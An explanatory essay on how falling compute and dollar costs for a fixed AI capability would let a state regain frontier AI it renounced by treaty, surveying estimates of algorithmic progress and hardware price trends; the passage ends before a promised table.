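# How the falling cost of a fixed AI capability erodes a state's promise not to build it

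## What does it mean to give up frontier AI, and why would falling costs undo it?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given date. Some researchers want states to agree by treaty not to develop AI beyond a stated limit, because they expect stronger systems to threaten national security or human survival. Such a commitment is a renunciation, in which the state keeps using the AI it has but gives up the option of building something better. So far such agreements exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contains a full draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, restrict research into better methods and bring most AI chips under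 inspection.

When a state promises not to build frontier AI, the capability it gives up is still expensive. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computing for a very large training run costs about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The promise reassures other states partly because building frontier AI takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide and slow to assemble. But the cost of reaching any given level of AI falls from year to year, so a state can regain the ability to build what it gave up without breaking any rule.

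### The basic terms

Training a model means exposing it to data and adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. In an example from Heim and Koessler, a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated 312 trillion operations a second. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 such chips a week.

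The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI system has reached at a given date. A neural network named AlexNet set the frontier in image recognition in 2012. A *fixed capability level* is a specific level of performance used for comparison across years, such as AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute it takes to reach such a level with the methods and data of a given date. In 2014, a network named GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's level with less than a quarter of the training compute.

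An *open-weight model*, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B's training compute at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which people who download the model don't have to pay for.

### Why agreements limit compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to ban capabilities, since those are what states fear, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing it afterwards is too late for a ban, because by then the model exists and is easy to copy. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models fill about one terabyte, and a state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

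A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and the owner of the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists further advantages of compute over the other ingredients of AI: chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, their owners can deny others access to them, and they come from only a few suppliers. The paper compares compute to uranium. A compute limit is also hard to evade on the day it takes effect because, as Heim and Koessler point out, less compute produces a weaker model when the methods stay the same.

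Over several years, though, the methods change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with gpt-oss-20b of 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. If negotiators in 2020 had set a limit at GPT-3's compute to keep out anything better than GPT-3, the limit would have allowed gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI has likened the effect to inflation, except that a unit of compute gains value over time, so a unit in 2019 was worth more than one in 2012. A limit in FLOP therefore corresponds to a particular capability only at the date when someone sets it.

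Advocates of compute limits know that better algorithms weaken them. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used for good models in 2025, partly as a buffer against such improvements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as a practical proxy but says new methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this form of control. It also lists ways to raise capability with little or no extra training compute, such as letting a finished model work longer on each problem, or fine-tuning it, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute.

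### OpenAI's 2020 measurement

In modern AI, the idea of fixing a capability and tracking the compute needed to reach it goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they trained later networks, mostly from open-source versions, until each matched AlexNet's performance. They calculated the compute each network used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. OpenAI published the results as a list of record holders, given here in FLOP.

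| Network | Date | FLOP to reach AlexNet's level | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44× |

A 44-fold fall in seven years means the required compute halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Hernandez and Brown stress that the two gains multiply, so better methods and better chips together would have cut the cost of AlexNet-level training by a factor of nearly 500.

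The number is less certain than it looks because AlexNet's training continued long after the network had almost reached its final accuracy. If training had stopped at 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the gain would be 30-fold. The rate also varied by task. In translation, the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, though that figure comes from comparing just two systems. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months, and argued that an accuracy target as low as AlexNet's tends to understate progress.

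The method also misses the research that brought a capability within reach, because it measures only from when the capability first appears. Hernandez and Brown discuss this limitation at length, and they suspect that costs often fall faster in that early phase. The limitation hardly matters when a state renounces a level somebody has already reached, but it matters a good deal for a level beyond the frontier, because the cost of that level may be falling without anyone being able to observe it.

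Later studies apply the same idea to general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability, looks in each group for later models that used less compute, and fits a line in each group that has at least three. Epoch AI cautions that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

### The erosion argument

With these terms the argument takes four steps.

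1. A state renounces a capability level that costs C to reach on the day it signs. The agreement lets it keep resources R, which are smaller than C.
2. C falls. Researchers find better methods and data, chip makers sell more operations per dollar, and developers release models that spare others the training.
3. R stays the same or grows, since the state keeps its data centres to run existing models and may add to them.
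4. At some date C drops below R. The state can now build what it renounced, and it has committed no breach to get there.

If the ratio C/R shrinks by a factor r each year, that date arrives after ln(C/R) / ln(r) years. Suppose the renounced level takes 1,000 times the compute that the state may keep, and that R does not grow. At AlexNet's rate, the date is about 13 years away. Barnett cites estimates for more recent AI that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall per year, which would shorten the wait to a little over six years at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. As long as costs keep falling, a slower rate only delays the date.

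If the overseers have left the FLOP limit unchanged by that date, training a model at the renounced level takes less compute than the limit, and the state may train it openly. If they have lowered the limit in time, the training is still illegal, but it fits on a cluster small enough to escape inspection. Barnett treats these as separate problems and says that control by compute probably ends when someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or cover a great deal from the start.

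The falling cost is the step in the argument most open to attack. Scher and colleagues target it directly with a draft that bans research into better training methods, because they argue that a limit on chips alone lets capability rise through algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works with a limit on compute and accepts that it would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

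### Compute, money and skill

"Cost" can mean three things, including compute and money, and they need not fall together. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate compute from money with two functions. The first uses hardware prices to convert dollars into operations, and the second uses algorithmic efficiency to convert operations into performance. A better algorithm reduces both the compute and the money needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while a cheaper chip reduces only the money.

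The compute needed for a fixed capability and its price in dollars can fall at very different rates. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach a higher score on ImageNet, 92.9%. In a public contest to reach that score cheaply, entrants cut the price from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, helped by cheaper cloud services and by software that kept the chips busier. A poor state would benefit from all of that extra saving, but a limit set in FLOP would not account for any of it.

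Skill is harder to quantify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Better methods can lower this barrier too. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, a standard technique that steadies training, the network failed to learn. They suspected that it needed carefully chosen starting values, which batch normalisation spares its users from having to find. But EfficientNet, the last record holder, owed much of its efficiency to an automated search through possible designs, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute used in that search. The whole project may therefore not have needed less compute, even though the final training run did. A state that copies the published design can skip the search.

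Released weights cut all three costs because a state can download the model instead of training it, and the release cannot be recalled. The state still has to pay to run the model, but Barnett writes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A release helps a renouncing state only up to the level of the released model.

### When all states stop, and when only some do

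If every state able to develop frontier AI stops, the frontier stands still, and a state that regains the capability it gave up is back at the frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both comply and the capability gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. The time the follower would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate any real country's position. They assume, among other things, that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, which a strict agreement might well prevent.

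If only some states stop, others will eventually advance the frontier. How soon depends on which states stay outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Finke considers a case like the second, in which China and the members of NATO sign an agreement but states with much weaker AI programmes do not.

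Outsiders' research keeps lowering costs, and whatever they publish or release reaches the states that stopped, so the old capability comes back within those states' reach sooner. But outsiders can also use the cheaper methods to advance the frontier. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which brings a given performance within reach of smaller budgets, from a performance effect, which lets a given budget buy more performance. The access effect lets a state that renounced frontier AI regain its old level. Meanwhile, outsiders with large budgets use the performance effect to go further, so by the time the state could build what it gave up, that may no longer be the frontier.

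## How fast does the training compute for a fixed capability fall?

Barnett cites yearly falls ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The low end comes from a study of how well language models predict text, with data up to 2023, and the high end comes from benchmark scores from 2023–2025. The two estimates use different methods and count different improvements, so the range does not describe the uncertainty in a single quantity.

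*Catch-up progress* is the factor by which the least compute needed to match an existing capability level falls each year. *Frontier progress* is the extra capability that better methods give the most advanced developers at a given amount of compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Surpassing an existing level with less compute is catch-up progress, and measuring it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress also requires knowing what the methods behind GPT-4.5 would have achieved at a much larger scale, which takes an expensive experiment or an extrapolation.

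A state that gave up a capability and now wants it only has to catch up with developers that already have it. They have shown that it can be built, some have published their methods, and their models may supply training data (distillation). These advantages can make catch-up progress faster than progress at the frontier.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is an equation for how performance improves as developers enlarge a model and its training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

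L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

Better methods are assumed to have the same effect as a larger model and a larger dataset. A model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and released t years after a reference date, is treated as having N × exp(at) parameters and D × exp(bt) tokens. Fitting this relationship to models of many sizes and release dates gives estimates of a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln(2)/(a + b) years. If a and b were both 0.5, for example, it would halve about every 8.3 months and fall 2.7-fold in a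 year.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012–2023 on three standard text collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, and had all the necessary information for 231 of them. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted results for models left out of the fit. The version they chose accounts for about 91% of the variation in those held-out results. Its estimated halving time for the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×.

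*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* had earlier used the same approach to estimate the nine-month halving time for image recognition. The 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, which means the training compute needed falls by a factor of between 8 and 1.4 per year.

The language-model result covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly ten times the compute on science and mathematics tests. A rate that omits such gains is probably too low for the AI of 2026.

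The equation also treats every developer as equally good at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Whitfill also found an error in the study's code. Correcting it hardly changed the central figure, but a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× a year.

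A third problem is that the method credits better algorithms with any improvement that compute and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, and argues that the usual equation is wrong if new methods save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues tried versions that allow for this. Those versions predicted the held-out results about as well as the chosen one, so the data can't show which is right.

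Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption that all developers are equally good. They analyze the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions. They model each score as the result of training compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to the model. The period effect, which captures progress that all developers share, implies that reaching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, than in the first, which ended in September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.4 a year.

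That is close to the older result for text prediction, but the differences between developers are much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A gap of that size corresponds to three years of the progress that developers share. What a state can build therefore depends a good deal on which developers' methods it can learn.

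### Fitting a scale of general capability

Single benchmarks don't last long enough for a good time series, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. Its main estimate of algorithmic progress then uses a simpler equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The slope k is the increase in C for each unit increase in ln(F), and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. They had only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each, and the average slope was 0.168. They then used k to calculate b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at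 the frontier of capability. To keep C constant as b rises, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297/0.168 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The answer is very sensitive to k. The slope from LLaMA 2 alone implies a fall of about 4× a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 implies about 20×. With statistical error included, the results from the three families are consistent with anything from no progress to a 50× fall a year. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

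Other choices also change the result. When they estimate k from all models at once, they get 2.7× a year, which they expect is too low. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes to compute some of the gains that came from methods. A regression with a time term on the same kind of data gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Because compute and methods improved together, the estimate depends largely on how an analyst divides the gains between them.

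### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The second method doesn't need to divide the credit, because it follows the compute itself:

1. Choose a score, or a narrow range of scores.
2. List the models that reached it, with their release dates and estimated training compute.
3. Keep the first of them, and after that only models that used less compute than every earlier one.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against time and fit a straight line. If the line drops by one power of ten a year, the required compute falls tenfold a year.

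This measures catch-up progress almost by definition, because the line includes any reduction in training compute, whether it came from a better design, better data or help from a stronger model. But few models set records, so each line rests on a handful of points. Errors in compute estimates also don't cancel out. Underestimating a model's compute may create a false record, whereas overestimating it usually just removes the model from the line, unless it is the first model.

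*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this method to check its main estimate. Across ten ranges of capability, the training compute needed falls by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two highest values, 300× and 400×, come from overlapping ranges, so they are hardly independent evidence of very fast progress. The researchers consider the check less reliable than their main estimate and use GPT-5 to show how it can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed.

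Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. Among large developers, its compute fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Averaged over the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, those declines are about 6× and 60× a year.

At the frontier, the same data show that the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues find that this growth alone can account for the entire rise in the top score. Frontier developers were using more compute to improve performance, while others reached old levels with much less. Slow efficiency gains at the frontier therefore give a renouncing state's rivals little assurance that the capability it renounced will continue to require a lot of compute.

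### A faster estimate for 2023–2025

Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, produced the 60× figure that Barnett cites. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Among models from March 2023 to September 2025, he drew lines through those trained with the least compute at twelve score levels.

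The median line implies that the required compute falls 16× a year, halving about every three months. Scher also calculated an average weighted by his judgement of how good the data are at each level. That average is 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months.

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from one score level. At 45 points on the index, the line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, based on six record-setting models released within seven months. Without that level, the same weights give a fall of about 25× a year. The median is the safer summary because a single extreme line barely affects it.

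Two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the kind of change behind these rates. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute comes to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher adds 10% for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B. This model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so training it takes much less compute. Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one eleventh of the older model's. When it reasons at length before it answers, it outperforms the older model.

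An elevenfold fall in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 46× a year. The same fall would take 7.1 months at 57× a year and a little over ten months at 16×. But Scher picked two models that were both unusually efficient for their time, so comparing them can show whether the faster rate is possible, but not whether it is typical.

The newer model also produced about 60 million tokens on the full index, against 8.5 million for the older one, so it can cost more to run even though it is smaller. The reduction in training compute doesn't depend entirely on this longer output, because the two models perform about equally well before post-training, when neither reasons at length.

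### Objections to the faster estimate

One critic argued that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI, the critic said, had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so any model that followed looked like a breakthrough. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought the drop was large for two data points.

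The critic also proposed separate rates for catching up with wasteful developers and with efficient ones. If the first developer to reach the forbidden level wasted compute, its competitors can remove the waste quickly, but only once. A negotiator who mistook that drop in training compute for a yearly rate would expect the state to regain the capability sooner than it could.

Errors in the data can have a similar effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× because the database listed the wrong compute for a couple of models. He corrected the errors he found, but others may remain, and the method is more likely to pick up errors that understate a model's compute.

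Another objection is that a small new model may match an older model's score without matching its ability, because developers increasingly train with popular benchmarks in mind and test questions get into training data. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for the effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers publicize with benchmarks they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized ones, which could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it corresponds to about a factor of two in compute at the study's average slope. That would lower the estimates, but most of the fast progress would remain.

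Training compute doesn't measure all the compute a reasoning model needs, because these models reduce training partly by using more compute on each answer. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous uses, and points to research in which AI systems produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The critic replied that running costs do matter for harder tasks, closer to the limit of what AI can usefully do. A renouncing state could run a reasoning model in the data centres it keeps, so it would often have the extra compute each answer needs.

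Many closed models are missing from the data because their developers do not disclose training compute. Scher gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which reached the level of Grok 3 earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, including it would lower the starting point of the line and make the fall less steep. The critic expected that missing models would more often make progress look slower than it was. Nobody outside the companies can check which effect is larger.

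The two still nearly agreed. The critic conceded that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress, and Scher's own estimate, after weighing the other research, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### The forecast for September 2026

Scher turned this view into a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. Scher predicted that within a year the lowest training compute of any model scoring at least 65 would fall to about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

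The deadline has passed, but the forecast is hard to settle as Scher wrote it, because it depends on the Intelligence Index as it stood in late 2025. Scher expected the mix of benchmarks in the index to change, and a score of 65 on a different mix would not represent the same capability.

Someone could still check the forecast approximately by testing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small models of 2026 on the same version of the index, if they had credible compute figures for the small models. Even then, the result might be largely inconclusive, because if the required compute had fallen only threefold, the lowest-compute model would have used about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still within Scher's interval.

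### Pooling the estimates

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at a much lower figure by averaging four rates. The paper asks whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips or researchers. It expresses each rate in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor:

| What became more efficient | Log points per year | Yearly factor | Weight |
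|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training image recognition models | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

Tadepalli estimates the average at 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or about 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli puts half the weight on the efficiency of running models because the paper's argument depends on how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. For a state that has to train a forbidden model, the three training rates are more relevant, and their simple average is about 2× a year.

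Even that average measures something narrower than catch-up progress. None of the three training rates uses models released after 2023 or counts post-training. The lowest draws on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. That rate excludes the scale-dependent improvements that made up most of the gain. Tadepalli calls the estimates noisy and finds that uncertainty about the rate they estimate outweighs all the other uncertainties in his model combined.

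### Which rate suits a state that is catching up

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so the table lists what each one measures. It also converts halving times to yearly factors.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Interval or range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | not given | Least compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2.5× | 1.4×–8× | Average progress in image recognition |
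| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.4×, later 1.5×–64× | Average progress in text prediction before post-training, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.4× | not given | Gains common to all developers, 2022–2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest models | about 6× or 60× | large developers or all developers | Least compute for a fixed exam score, 2023–2025 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6× | 1×–50× | Better methods and data at the capability frontier |
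| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | about 10× | 2×–400× | Least compute for a fixed capability |
| Scher, cheapest models | 16× or 57× | median or weighted average | Least compute for a fixed index score, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI, newsletter author's judgement | 10× | 2×–50× | All training, including post-training |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5×–7.5× | Mixture of training and running efficiency |

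A state catching up can use every kind of saving, so the rows on least compute for a fixed capability fit it best. For recent language models, the less extreme figures in those rows lie between 6× and 16× a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 10× falls in the middle, and its interval of 2× to 50× fairly reflects how uncertain the rate is. The familiar 3× leaves out post-training, so it works better as a cautious lower figure than as a central estimate.

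Still, better algorithms alone may not explain the rate of 10× a year. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gap. If much of it comes from better training data, a state would have to obtain or produce such data as well as copy the published design.

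The model that reaches a given capability with the least training compute also comes from whichever developer happened to be best at making small models. A state with an average laboratory and no access to others' private methods may gain only the 3.4× or so that all developers share, but a state that hosts one of the most efficient developers could gain much more. Other parties to an agreement often won't know which kind of state they are dealing with. If they wrongly assume the slower rate, the state will regain the capability sooner than they expect.

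The state in the earlier example may keep a thousandth of the compute that the forbidden level required when it signed. If the requirement falls 10× a year, that compute will be enough to reach the forbidden level in three years. At 2× a year it takes ten years, and at 50× less than two.

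## How fast does the cost in money fall, for training and for use?

The computing bill for a training run is the number of operations needed divided by the number that a dollar buys:

cost in dollars = FLOP needed / FLOP per dollar

Yearly gains in methods and hardware therefore multiply. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability level threefold each year, while a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations as the year before. The cost then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, each year. The very large training run that Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million would cost $18 million after one year, $4.6 million after two and $1.2 million after three. With better methods alone, it would cost $2.6 million after three years.

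In this example, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the fall in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a state that is catching up, the central estimate is that the compute needed falls 10× a year. At that rate, the cost falls 13× a year and hardware accounts for only a tenth of the fall.

The cost of training also depends on how busy the chips are. Training runs don't reach a chip's full rated speed, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A team that goes from 30% to 40% of the rated speed cuts its cost by a quarter, using the same chips and number of operations. A state without experienced engineers would probably pay more at first than an estimate based only on chip prices.

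### How fast chips get cheaper

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys in chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 40% a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of around 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Even the faster rate is well below most estimates of progress in methods.

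Pilz and colleagues report that specialised chips, such as those built to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, raised price performance by up to a factor of ten on top of the trend. Gains from shorter numbers are hard to repeat because each step leaves fewer digits to drop.

Both rates apply to buyers who can get the best chips. A state under export controls may face a different trend. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to improve its products substantially by 2030, but expects the controls to limit Huawei's most important ways to scale up.

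Prices can also rise for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises two findings from May 2026 that point to this risk. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, and demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them. If memory doubled in price and chip makers raised their prices in proportion to component costs, a chip would cost nearly two-thirds more, which would undo about two years of progress at 30% a year. If chip makers added only the extra cost of the memory, the increase would be smaller, because the price of a chip also covers other costs and profit.

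Such a shortage would slow the fall in the cost of a fixed capability, but probably not stop it. Methods improve threefold a year, so the price of compute would have to triple within a year to cancel the gain. If the price rose by two-thirds, the cost of training would still fall by a factor of 1.8 that year.

### Chips already sold

A state doesn't need to buy new chips if it already has enough or can get them from someone who does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the specific companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

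A week-long training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues needs about 5,300 A100 chips at their rated speed, so a hundred thousand chips could do 19 of these runs at once. This somewhat overstates the danger, because the chips without a known owner are probably spread over many places, and a large training run needs its chips joined by a fast network. But fewer chips have to be in one place as methods improve. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a capability that takes 5,300 chips today will take 530 a year from now and 53 in two years.

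If a developer already owns the chips, the main remaining costs of a training run are electricity, staff and the other work the chips could have done. A rise in the price of new chips hardly affects the costs of electricity and staff, but it makes the other work more valuable. That would matter to a company that rents out its chips, but less to a government determined to train a forbidden model.

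### Paying again for the same result

The most direct evidence on money comes from what people paid for the same result at different dates. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is at least a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8× a year.

We can check this result against the two separate trends. The compute needed for image recognition fell about 2.5× a year, and chips improved 1.4× a year. Together, these imply that the cost fell 3.5× a year, close to what buyers saw. The match is partly luck, because the 2.5× rate for methods is very uncertain. Two prices are also too few to show whether the cost fell steadily or mostly in one early burst.

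The second case is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. Mosaic sold tools and services for training models, so it had a commercial interest in the claim.

Both rates are far below the 13× a year that follows from the central estimate of catch-up progress. But both cases end by 2022, before developers of small models could learn much from reasoning models or train on their outputs, and neither case required the model to reason at length. The two rates are therefore best treated as a cautious lower figure for how fast the cost in money falls, much as 3× a year is for compute. They cover only the computing for training, so a state that had to repeat failed runs would pay more.

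### Separating hardware from algorithms in the price of use

A state that has trained a model must also pay to run it, and running it for a whole country costs much more than running it for a few specialists. Companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token, and their prices are the best public evidence of how fast running costs fall.

Gundlach and colleagues collected these prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They multiplied each model's lowest available prices by the number of tokens it used on a test to get the cost of running the whole test. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive if its answers are very long.

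They looked at three tests. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, OTIS Mock AIME of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of problems in real software. For their main estimate they removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would not choose it. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

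The logit of a score Y, written as a fraction, is ln(Y/(1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where the same number of points represents a larger change in ability. The coefficient β2 is the rate at which the natural logarithm of the cost changes over time, t, when the score stays the same. If β2 is −1.6 a year, for example, the cost falls by a factor of exp(1.6), or about 5, each year.

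A price can fall because hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve or profits shrink. To remove most of the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any company may offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the yearly fall in these models' prices by the yearly fall in hardware costs and attributed the result to better algorithms. The table gives the yearly factors with 90% intervals.

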